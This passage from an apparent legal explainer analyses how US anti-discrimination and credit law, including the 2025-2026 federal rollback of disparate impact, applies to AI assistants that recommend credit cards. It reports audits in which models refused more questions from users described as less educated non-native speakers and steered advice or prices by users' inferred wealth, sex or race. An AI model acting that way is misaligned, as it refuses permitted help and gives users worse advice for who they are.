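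The remedy is to run the conversation hundreds of times in each version. If Claire's exact messages produce the fee card 95% of the time for a woman and 5% of the time for a man, there is little doubt that the user's sex caused the difference. Nobody could have rerun the Georgia trials, so in this respect a plaintiff complaining about software is better off than one complaining about people. But she would need the same model, with the system prompt, memories and account data it had that day. The company holds all of these, and it may have retired the model or changed the prompt by the time a judge orders it to hand them over.

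Reruns would also help with the usual framework for circumstantial evidence. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes how this works in employment cases. The plaintiff makes an initial showing, the employer offers a legitimate reason, and the plaintiff then has to prove that the reason is a pretext. If the company says the model responded to Claire's salary, her expert can keep the salary fixed and change only her sex. The explanation the assistant gave her at the time is poor evidence either way, since a model can write a plausible reason for either card.

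The person who sues must also be someone the model treated worse. Fair housing groups have long sent pairs of testers, one Black and one white, to ask about the same apartment. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a Black tester sue an agent who had falsely told her that nothing was available, even though she had no plans to rent. The white tester, who was told the truth, had no such claim. By analogy, a woman who took part in a field audit and got worse advice might be able to sue under a statute that gives people a right to equal information or service. A counterfactual audit uses simulated women, so it has no participant who could bring that claim.

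None of these tests can establish what the company intended. Claire would need the company's internal records to show that: the system prompt, the reasons for giving the model access to users' profiles, and any audit that found the same difference before the company released the model.

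## When is it disparate impact, and how much of that theory survives?

A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent, so Claire could bring one without internal records of the company's motives. Disparate impact is also the only theory that could cover the income and same-answer versions of the credit card example. But only some statutes recognize it, and since April 2025 most federal agencies have stopped enforcing it.

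### The three steps

Duke Power, a North Carolina electricity company, kept its Black employees in its lowest-paid department until 1965. When Title VII took effect that year, the company required new employees in its other departments to have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. In the state, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. White employees who joined before these rules did the same jobs well without a diploma. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the business needs them.

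Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, after a 1989 Supreme Court decision weakened the theory. A claim now has three steps.

1. The plaintiff identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

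The first step is hard to apply to a language model, which has billions of numerical settings and no written rule. The 1991 Act helps somewhat by letting a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. But that provision covers only employment.

Outside employment, the leading case is *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A nonprofit complained that Texas had approved too many subsidized housing projects in mostly Black parts of Dallas and too few in white suburbs. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, partly because the phrase "otherwise make unavailable" refers to results rather than motives. But the Court also said that a claim based on a statistical disparity fails unless the plaintiff can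 point to a policy of the defendant's that causes it. The Court wanted to protect defendants from liability for disparities they did not create, and to avoid pushing them toward racial quotas. The nonprofit later lost in the trial court because it had not identified such a policy.

### A worked example

In this invented example, 400 men and 400 women ask an assistant over one month which of the two credit cards to get. Each spends $6,000 a year by card, so the no-fee card would suit all 800. The assistant works as it did in the income version, and recommends the no-fee card to 240 men and 180 women.

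The rates are 60% for men (240/400) and 45% for women (180/400), so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is usually evidence of adverse impact, and the women's rate is below that threshold.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician would compare it with the gap that chance typically produces. Of all 800 users, 52.5% got the no-fee card, so the test statistic is

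z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.15 / 0.0353 ≈ 4.2.

This gap is more than four standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one that large about once in 50,000 tries. In jury and employment cases from 1977, the Supreme Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious.

The two measures can disagree. With the same rates but only 40 men and 40 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but z would be 1.3, which is not statistically significant. With 40,000 of each and rates of 60% and 59%, z would be a significant 2.9, although the ratio of 0.98 would look harmless. A popular assistant has so many users that almost any difference will be statistically significant, so the parties would probably argue about the size of the difference.

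Claire still has to identify a practice. She could name the use of hesitant wording as a sign of poor credit, and her expert could rerun all 800 conversations with the hesitant phrases removed. If the gap fell from 15 percentage points to 5, the wording would account for 10 of those points. The company might reply that it did not make women hesitant or lower their salaries. That reply would largely fail under *Griggs*. Duke Power had not run the state's segregated schools either, but what mattered was that it had chosen a job requirement that carried the effects of unequal schooling into employment.

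The company has a better argument at the second step. A refused application wastes the user's time and can slightly lower their credit score, so an adviser has good reason to consider the odds of approval. Salary is relevant to those odds, but the company would need evidence that hesitant wording is too, and a judge may doubt that it is.

At the third step, Claire could propose that the assistant run the issuer's pre-approval check, which does not affect a credit score, before recommending a card. If 300 men and 280 women pass, the rates become 75% and 70%, the ratio rises to 0.93, and z drops to 1.6. More people of both sexes also get the card that suits them. The company could object that such checks cost money and require personal data, but apps inside ChatGPT already match offers to users' credit records.

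### When everyone gets the same answer

In the same-answer version, everybody gets the fee card, so comparing recommendations shows no disparity. Claire has to measure results instead. If 50% of the men who ask and 35% of the women spend more than $9,500 a year, the recommendation is right for those shares of each group, and the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 0.70. Duke Power's diploma rule was also uniform, and the disparity appeared only when the Court looked at who could meet it.

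The comparison with *Griggs* is imperfect because Duke Power's rule excluded people from jobs, while Claire remains free to choose the other card. A court would have to accept poor advice as the injury. The company might also deny that failing to ask a question is a policy. Claire's case is strongest at the third step, since asking about yearly spending would take almost no effort and give everyone better answers.

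Language is a more realistic example of uniform treatment with unequal results. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *One Language, Many Gaps*, asked speakers of African American Vernacular English to rewrite more than 1,200 coding, math and reasoning questions in their dialect. The meaning stayed the same, but almost all the models they tested did significantly worse on the rewritten questions. The questions didn't identify who was asking. A model might infer race from dialect and act on it, but it can also be worse at understanding a dialect that was rare in its training data.

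Hesitant wording has similar effects. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues added typos, extra spaces or uncertain phrases to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. Four models then advised patients to manage their condition at home about 7% to 9% more often, and made more errors for women than for men.

The gaps between languages can be larger. In *MMLU-ProX* (2025), Xuan, Yang and colleagues gave models the same exam questions in several languages, and the best models scored above 70% in English but around 40% in Swahili. Newer models have replaced all the models tested in these studies and have probably narrowed some of the gaps.

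Other differences look like language effects but are responses to a description of the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2026), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put short biographies of users before questions in standard English. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, refused about 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The questions were worded the same way in both cases, so the model was responding to the biography. If the biography had mentioned only national origin, the claim would be one of disparate treatment.

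The disparity in the dialect results can look much larger when measured by error rates than by success rates. Suppose a model misunderstands 5% of questions in standard English and 10% in another dialect. The ratio of the success rates, 90% to 95%, is about 0.95, which easily passes the four-fifths guideline. Yet the model misunderstands speakers of the second dialect twice as often. The third step is also harder than in Claire's case. Collecting more training text in the dialect, or having the model restate each question in standard English first, might help, but the plaintiff would have to show that it works at a reasonable cost.

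### Dearer flights for richer users

Wealth, like income, is generally not a protected characteristic, but it correlates with race. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, the median white family had $285,000 in wealth and the median Black family had $44,900. An assistant that tailors advice to wealth will therefore tend to give white and Black users different advice.

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University measured this kind of tailoring in *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026). They gave 13 models access to a catalog of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, priced from $91 to $883, and to information about a fictional user. The 32 users covered every combination of high and low wealth, senior and junior jobs, good and poor health, stable and disrupted lives, and rich and poor neighborhoods, so each wealthy user had a poorer counterpart who was otherwise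 identical. The team also tested health insurance and doctoral programs, for about 325,000 experiments in total.

Each model recommended five options, and the researchers calculated

Δ = (average price recommended to wealthy users) − (average price recommended to poorer users).

Eight of the 13 models chose significantly more expensive options for wealthy users in every category with usable results. When the models could look up a full profile, the price gap for flights was $198 with Claude Opus 4.8, $177 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $92 with GPT-5.5. Nobody had told the models to consider wealth, and some of the gap remained when they had to infer income from emails alone. Opus 4.8 had a gap of $248 after opening two emails and $59 with access to all ten, perhaps because it opened the financial ones first.

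When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8. Good service can't explain these gaps, though it might explain many of the other differences, because a richer traveler may prefer business class. OpenAI responded that the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026).

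The models' tendency to charge richer users more does not seem to depend on who profits. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) varied a booking site's commission on sponsored flights from 1% to 20%, which barely changed the behavior of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. Its behavior depended heavily on whether the user could afford the higher fare.

Priyanshu and colleagues never varied race, and every user was called Alex. But if a model responds only to wealth, the average racial gap equals Δ times the difference between the groups' shares of wealthy users. If Δ is $198 and, to use invented shares, 60% of white users and 30% of Black users are wealthy, white users would see flights that are about $59 more expensive on average. Real differences would probably be smaller, because the study used only two extreme levels of wealth.

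It isn't obvious which group that harms, because white users lose if a lower fare is better and Black users lose if a better seat is. The law is also not fully settled on whether white plaintiffs can bring disparate impact claims about race at all. The doctoral programs are a clearer case, because the models steered wealthy applicants toward higher-ranked programs and poorer applicants toward fully funded ones, although all had the same undergraduate background. A Black applicant could plausibly describe the missing higher-ranked programs as a lost opportunity. The developer would answer that funding matters more to someone without savings.

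The study also provides evidence for the third step. When the researchers blocked access to financial information, the flight gap for Opus 4.8 fell from $198 to $4. When they instead blocked the neighborhood field, an obvious proxy for race, the gap remained large at $214. The gap also fell close to zero for most of the capable models when the user gave an explicit price limit, so an assistant could ask for a budget instead of reading bank statements.

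### The federal retreat

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which declared a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." He also directed agencies in the order to give such cases low priority. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so agencies have carried out the policy through the regulations and enforcement decisions they control. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, stopped investigating disparate impact complaints.

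In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. It relied on *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which the Supreme Court said that Title VI itself covers only intentional discrimination and that individuals cannot sue to enforce agencies' impact rules. The health department has followed with its own final rule, which KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) analyzes. A federally funded hospital whose AI assistant handles some patients' English badly therefore faces less risk of federal enforcement than it did in 2024.

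HUD (2026), the housing department, proposed in January to delete its regulation on discriminatory effects and leave the matter to the courts. It argued that the rule no longer reflected current law, and that since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) judges need not defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Comments closed on February 13, after 30 days instead of the department's usual 60. The repeal needs a final rule to take effect, and even then the Fair Housing Act and *Inclusive Communities* would remain in place. HUD wrote that its proposal would not affect any rights or obligations.

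The most ambitious step came on June 9, 2026, when DOJ Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone. On its reading, the theory covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid purpose. The opinion also treats aptitude tests as presumptively related to the job, which is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Court struck down aptitude tests among other practices.

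The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2-0 on August 7, 2026, to give up the disparate-impact theory. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* covers credit law, where the main federal regulator had dropped the theory in April, and Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. Section 5 mattered more for assistants because it applies to most of the economy, and a former commissioner had wanted to use it to fill the gaps between sector laws, where general-purpose assistants fall. The FTC will now bring no discrimination claims of any kind under Section 5, though it says it will still pursue intentional discrimination by lenders.

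### The reasons and the replies

The FTC's broadest argument is that regulators have enormous discretion over whom to accuse, because "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently". The premise is true, as the flight study illustrates well. But showing a disparity only gets a plaintiff through the first step. A company that can justify its practice wins unless someone shows it a better one, and the Texas nonprofit lost before getting that far. The FTC answers that the business defense protects companies little in practice, and that fear of lawsuits changes their behavior long before a trial.

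A second argument is that companies can only protect themselves by balancing their results by race or sex, which is itself discrimination. Justice Scalia raised this problem in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about a city that discarded a promotion exam because white firefighters had done best. The objection is strong against some remedies for assistants. For example, a developer could close the gap in the worked example by telling the model to recommend the no-fee card to more women, which would be disparate treatment. But the objection is weak against the pre-approval check and the question about spending, because both apply to everyone in the same way and neither requires information about anyone's sex.

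The FTC also calls the four-fifths guideline suspect and criticizes estimating people's race from surnames and addresses, which has high error rates for minorities. Companies that run assistants rarely know their users' race, so they would probably need such estimates to measure disparities. Random errors in the estimates tend to make a real gap look smaller rather than create a false one. If a method mislabels 20% of each of two equally sized groups, a true gap of 15 percentage points appears as (1 − 2 × 0.2) × 15 = 9 points. But errors that depend on income or neighborhood can bias the result in either direction.

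The FTC has a good case based on the text of Section 5. The provision names no protected groups, forbidden forms of discrimination or defenses, and commissioners had used it against discrimination only since 2022, in cases that no court decided. That argument does not extend to Title VII, where Congress expressly set out the disparate-impact test.

The FTC adds that claims of intentional discrimination are sufficient because judges have experience detecting false excuses. For AI, this is the least convincing argument, because if a model learned a harmful pattern and nobody noticed, there is no false excuse to detect. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* makes this point, noting that most algorithmic models are not designed to discriminate. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee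 at the EEOC, raised a similar concern about biased AI hiring tools.

### What remains

| Law | Status of impact claims |
|---|---|
| Title VII (employment) | In the statute; private suits continue without EEOC investigations |
| Fair Housing Act | Recognized by the Supreme Court; private suits continue |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Federal regulators now reject them |
| Title VI (federally funded programs) | Several agencies have dropped them; individuals cannot sue |
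| FTC Act | The FTC has renounced them |
| Section 1981 and California's Unruh Act | Generally require intent, apart from disability claims under the Unruh Act |
| Human rights laws in places such as New Jersey and the District of Columbia | Available, including against public accommodations |

The Justice Department's opinion binds federal agencies but not courts. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* points out that private claims remain available unless courts rule otherwise, though age claims by job applicants raise a separate problem. But private suits are a poor substitute for government investigations when the evidence is statistical, because a regulator can demand the recommendations that every user received.

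State officials may do some of that work. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025. Its residents, like those of the District of Columbia, may therefore have a claim in the income and same-answer versions if a court treats the assistant as a public accommodation.

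### State AI laws

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law against AI discrimination. It would have required developers and deployers of AI used in important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unlawful differences in impact. It never took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed it on May 14, 2026, and replaced it with a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

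The replacement, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, shifts attention from the technology to its results, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). Its details were still in dispute in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to draft provisions on human review and on when a tool materially influences a decision. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the Chamber wanted at least a year's delay. EPIC, a privacy group, joined other consumer advocates in asking for stronger rules. A test of material influence fits a lender's scoring system better than a chat about credit cards, so the law may do little for Claire.

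Other states have taken different positions. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. A Texas law that took effect the same day forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and says that disparate impact alone does not prove intent. An employer whose AI has a disparate impact could therefore be liable under the Illinois law but not under the Texas one.

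The federal government is also trying to restrain the states. An executive order of December 2025 criticized Colorado's original law and asked the FTC to explain when state rules that alter AI outputs conflict with the federal ban on deception. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in April 2026, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) describes enforcement as suspended. The FTC responded to the order with a proposal on July 1. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that, under the proposal, companies may violate Section 5 if they train chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had already repealed its original law by then.

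Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The proposal also assumes that reducing a disparity makes answers less accurate, which is only sometimes true. Asking about yearly spending would make the card recommendations more accurate and less unequal, and so would understanding dialect better. Reducing a disparity lowers accuracy only when the feature that harms a group also predicts something useful. If hesitant users really are refused cards more often, a developer that tells its model to ignore hesitation loses some accuracy. The developer could face a complaint from a state if the model uses hesitation, or from the FTC if the developer removes it.

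## When would tailored advice about credit break lending law?

Claire's question is about a credit card, so the federal statute closest to her case is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A bank violates the Act if it treats a card applicant worse because she is a woman. The Act's coverage of advice given before an application is less clear. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, has narrowed the Act's reach with a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. Two groups of plaintiffs have asked federal courts to strike down the rule.

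### Who and what the Act covers

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to forbid credit discrimination based on sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and protected people who have used their rights under federal consumer credit law. A creditor may not discriminate against an applicant on any of these grounds "with respect to any aspect of a credit transaction".

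Regulation B defines the relevant terms. The CFPB's version governs most lenders. eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* reproduces the Federal Reserve's parallel version, which covers certain car dealers. An applicant is anyone who requests credit or has already received it. A credit transaction includes all of an applicant's dealings with the creditor about an application or an existing loan, from the first request for information to debt collection. Discriminating means treating one applicant less favorably than others.

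Credit is the right to defer payment of a debt, so it includes more than loans and cards. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* treats it as credit when a hospital lets a patient pay a bill later, so an assistant that arranges the hospital's payment plans has to follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act doesn't apply when an assistant helps the same patient choose a savings account, because no one is giving the patient credit.

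Claire's main difficulty is the word "applicant", since she has asked a question and not requested credit. Under the commentary, a bank employee who explains general loan terms has only answered an inquiry. Whatever the customer asked, the inquiry becomes an application if the bank evaluates the customer's information, decides to decline and tells the customer so. A chatbot could easily do this. If a bank's assistant reads Claire's salary and tells her that she would not qualify for the no-fee card, the bank has arguably rejected an application. It would then have to send her a written notice within 30 days, with either its specific reasons or an explanation of her right to ask for them. A vague reference to internal standards would not count as a specific reason.

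The commentary also gives examples of disparate treatment that resemble Claire's complaint. In one, a lender gives men fuller information than similarly situated women. In another, a lender tells minority applicants who ask about mortgages only about "subprime" and similar loans, which usually cost more. Both examples involve applicants, so they don't settle whether Claire is one. But they establish that a lender discriminates in a credit transaction when it steers an applicant through what it tells her.

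A lender also may not ask about an applicant's sex, with a few exceptions such as an optional "Ms." or "Mr." on a form. It may not consider sex in any aspect of a credit transaction unless some law permits it. That ban seems stricter than *Bostock*, under which a different answer is unlawful only if it is worse. Nor may a lender assume that women of a certain age will have children and lose income. A bank's assistant would probably break that rule if it took Claire's chats about maternity clothes as a sign that her income would fall.

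### When lenders may consider age

Age is the main exception. A lender may use it in a credit scoring system if the system is based on a sound statistical comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, the lender revalidates the system periodically, and the system does not count age against anyone aged 62 or over. For example, if a system gives 10 points to applicants under 30 and 20 points to those aged 30 to 61, it must give at least 20 points to everyone older.

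Under Regulation B, every other way of evaluating applicants is "judgmental". A lender using a judgmental method can consider age only to assess something specific about the individual, such as whether a person close to retirement will have enough income to repay a long loan. The lender may always favor applicants who are 62 or older.

A general language model would not qualify as a permitted scoring system, because its developer trained it to predict text, not repayments. A bank's assistant could therefore ask a 63-year-old how a pension will cover the payments, but it could not use the customer's age as a reason to recommend a more expensive card.

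### The end of disparate impact under Regulation B

Regulation B had recognized disparate impact since 1977. The CFPB removed it in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22 that adds a sentence stating that the Act does not provide for an "effects test". About 64,500 people and organizations commented on the proposal, and the CFPB adopted it unchanged. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which is suing over the rule, used four language models to sort the comments and reported that 96% of the unique comments opposed removing disparate impact (NFHA, 2026).

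The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of the statute. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court relied on words in the Fair Housing Act that refer to results, and Title VII has a similar phrase about practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee. The credit statute has no such phrase. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, relied on congressional reports from 1975 and 1976, one of which cited *Griggs* as a guide for the courts. The CFPB replies that those reports are not part of the law Congress enacted.

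Opponents note that courts setting punitive damages under the Act must consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that this provision may only distinguish degrees of intent, such as malice and recklessness. Opponents also point out that Congress put the phrase "on the basis of" into the credit statute after it appeared in *Griggs*. The CFPB replies that *Griggs* used "because of" in the same way, so the choice of phrase proves little.

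Section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act is the hardest provision for the CFPB to explain. It forbids discrimination in mortgage lending and, like the credit statute, does not mention effects, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB attributes this to the surrounding text, especially an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. But it concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after enacting the section. A plain ban on discrimination in lending can therefore support disparate impact claims if other evidence shows that Congress understood it that way, and opponents say the reports on the credit statute are such evidence.

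Lower courts have not settled whether the Act allows impact claims. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that accepted such claims with little analysis, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions, and two others that assumed without deciding that the claims exist. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) predicts that the trial and appeals courts in Washington would probably allow the claims, but that the claims would face "strong headwinds" in the Supreme Court.

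Courts need not accept the CFPB's reading, but a plaintiff may gain little from persuading a court to reject it. The Act protects lenders from civil liability for anything they do in good faith reliance on the official commentary, and this protection is meant to last even if a court later finds the commentary wrong. A bank that relies on the new text today could have a defense against a disparate impact claim for damages years from now.

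### What remains of proxies

The new commentary still forbids neutral criteria that serve as proxies if someone "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. An older passage, which the CFPB left in place, makes disparate treatment illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate".

The two passages are consistent enough when people make the decisions. A loan officer who is unknowingly curt with women treats them differently because of their sex, without using a proxy. A lender that rejects everyone from one postcode uses a neutral criterion, so its purpose matters.

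If the model guesses Claire's sex from her first name, her case could fall under either passage. If the model classifies her as a woman and acts on that, the bank has treated her differently by sex, even if no one intended it. If her name is instead a neutral criterion, she has to show that someone chose it in order to favor men. The first reading seems better where tests show that many women's names and the word "woman" produce the same change in the answer, because those names have little in common apart from the sex they suggest. A bank would still argue for the second reading, and the CFPB did not discuss models that find proxies on their own. The CFPB said that disparate impact could burden AI developers and make it harder to use their models to expand access to credit. Many commenters concluded instead that AI makes the theory more necessary.

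Mortgages are different because the Fair Housing Act also applies to them, and it would still allow disparate impact claims if HUD deleted its own regulation, as it has proposed. A bank whose assistant responds to hesitant wording could therefore face a disparate impact claim over what it says about home loans, but not under Regulation B over what it says about credit cards. State law may allow some of the claims that Regulation B doesn't, since Regulation B does not override state laws that protect applicants more. But Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the trade group challenged the rule in federal court in September, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices.

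### Discouraging people from applying

A lender could evade a law that protects only applicants by keeping unwanted customers from applying. The CFPB gives the example of a bank that puts up a sign offering credit only to people under 65. Since 1975, Regulation B has therefore forbidden statements that would discourage, on a prohibited basis, a reasonable person from applying.

The 2026 rule keeps this ban but narrows it. A statement now counts only if the lender knows or should know that it would make a reasonable person expect a refusal, or worse terms, because of a protected characteristic. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a short summary for the public, describes this as a focus on "statements of intent to discriminate". The rule itself is slightly broader, because a lender that should have known how its words would sound can violate it without intending to discriminate.

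Business practices, such as where a bank opens branches or advertises, no longer count as discouragement. Encouraging one group also does not count as discouraging people the message was not meant for. Critics said this would allow a sign reading "Whites encouraged to apply". The CFPB disagreed, because a sign in a window is meant for the general public and this one expresses a preference. It contrasted the sign with a mailed advertisement, which is meant for the person named on the envelope.

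A chatbot's reply is much more like the letter. If a bank's assistant warmly invites Daniel to apply for a card, the invitation cannot count as discouraging Claire, because he is its only intended recipient. To show discouragement, she would have to find something in her own conversation that suggested the bank would turn her down because she is a woman, and few assistants would write anything so blunt. The rule suits an age of signs and leaflets, when the people excluded by an unequal message could usually see it.

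As of mid-July, the Federal Reserve's version of the rule, which covers certain car dealers, still had the older, broader wording. A dealer's assistant and a bank's could therefore be subject to different tests for the same remark.

### Special-purpose credit programs

The Act allows some deliberate tailoring. Since 1976, lenders have been able to set up special-purpose credit programs for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit, and could limit them by race or sex. A bank could have offered small-business loans designed for women, for example. NFHA attributes $17.2 billion in economic benefits between 2022 and 2024 to programs whose loans were bought by the government-sponsored mortgage companies.

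For-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for a special purpose credit program. They may still use religion, marital status, age or public assistance income, but only with evidence that each participant would otherwise be refused credit because of that characteristic. Consumer groups objected that no lender would supply such evidence, since doing so would amount to admitting that it breaks the law outside the program. The new restrictions do not apply to programs that nonprofits run for their members or for disadvantaged people, or to programs that a statute expressly authorizes.

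A bank could once have told its assistant to mention a program to customers because they were Black. A for-profit bank can no longer offer that program in the same form. But the commentary still allows products for people with little credit history, and an assistant can ask customers about their credit history.

### The lawsuits

Fair housing and advocacy groups filed the first suit on May 27, 2026, in the federal district court in Washington. National Law Review's *Fair Housing Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Rollback* (2026) reports that they are challenging all three changes under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to stay within their authority and give reasons for what they do. In their complaint, the groups also describe the CFPB's cost-benefit analysis of the rule as full of "generalizations and assumptions", according to American Banker's *CFPB sued over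 new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*.

According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the plaintiffs also argue that Russell Vought, the CFPB's acting director, did not lawfully hold the post. They say the law on filling vacancies does not allow an acting appointment after the president has removed a Senate-confirmed director. If a court agreed, it could strike down the rule without deciding whether the Act covers disparate impact, and the CFPB could later try again under a properly appointed director.

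The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit on October 29 in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) sets out three objections in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*: the rule drops a ban on unjustified lending practices with discriminatory effects, weakens a protection that had stopped lenders from avoiding Black neighborhoods, and forbids programs that addressed documented disparities. Because the two suits are in different parts of the country, two appeals courts may eventually answer the same questions differently.

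### A bank's assistant that guesses the customer's sex

Suppose Claire asks a bank's own assistant about its cards. It guesses her sex from her name and recommends the fee card, but it offers the no-fee card to Daniel, whose finances are the same. If Claire follows the advice and applies, she counts as an applicant, and her complaint closely resembles the commentary's example of a lender that gives women less information than men. The bank needs a legitimate reason for the difference, and it can't rely on her salary because Daniel's is the same.

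If Claire gives up without applying, she may have no claim of her own because, as the CFPB points out, a customer must be an "aggrieved applicant" to sue under the Act. In *CFPB v. Townstone Financial* (2024), a federal appeals court accepted that the Act allows the CFPB to protect prospective applicants, but the agency had brought that case itself. State attorneys general can also enforce the Act, so a regulator would be in a better position to sue than Claire.

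If the assistant had tailored its answer only to her salary or hesitant wording, she would have to persuade a court that the CFPB misread the statute and then overcome the bank's good faith defense.

### An assistant that sounds less encouraging

Suppose a bank answers its phones with a voice assistant. It tells most callers that they look like a good fit and offers to start an application, but it tells callers with a Spanish accent that they may want to check the requirements first. The second message doesn't mention national origin, and each caller hears only their own conversation. Under the new test, a reasonable person would probably not conclude that the bank would refuse them because of their origin. A violation would have been easier to argue under the older test, which was whether the statement would discourage a reasonable person on a prohibited basis.

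The general ban on discrimination does not depend on what a caller believes. If testers read the same script in two accents, and the assistant offered to start an application on 90 of 100 calls in one accent and 60 of 100 in the other, that would be good evidence of less favorable treatment. But the ban protects applicants, and these callers have not applied. Someone who calls about an application already under way has a much better case.

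The bank's instructions to the assistant could also matter. The commentary still prohibits "interview scripts that discourage applications on a prohibited basis", and a system prompt is a kind of interview script. A bank would have trouble defending a prompt that told the assistant to be cautious with callers who speak accented English. If the assistant understood those callers less well without such an instruction, the bank would face a disparate impact claim, and so would be safer under the 2026 rule.

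### A general assistant that recommends cards

Regulation B's wider definition of a creditor includes businesses that refer customers to lenders, as well as anyone who regularly "selects or offers to select creditors to whom requests for credit may be made". Taken literally, that phrase could describe an assistant that answers "Which card should I get?" many thousands of times a day.

The commentary suggests a narrower meaning. Its examples are businesses, such as home builders, that help a particular customer finance a particular purchase. Claire's claim against OpenAI would therefore be weak if ChatGPT only named the card, but plausible if it also submitted the application.

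Under Regulation B, a company is not liable for another creditor's violation unless it knew or had reasonable notice of the practice before it became involved in the transaction. A card issuer that pays an assistant for referrals could say it did not know how the assistant chose cards. That defense would be weaker once researchers had published an audit showing that the assistant's choice depended on the user's sex.

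### What audits have measured

The clearest evidence of discrimination comes from experiments in which a model acts as the lender. In 2024, Donald Bowen, McKay Price and two co-authors gave language models real mortgage applications and varied only the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended denying Black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than otherwise identical white applicants. In the main test, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and narrowed the gap in interest rates.

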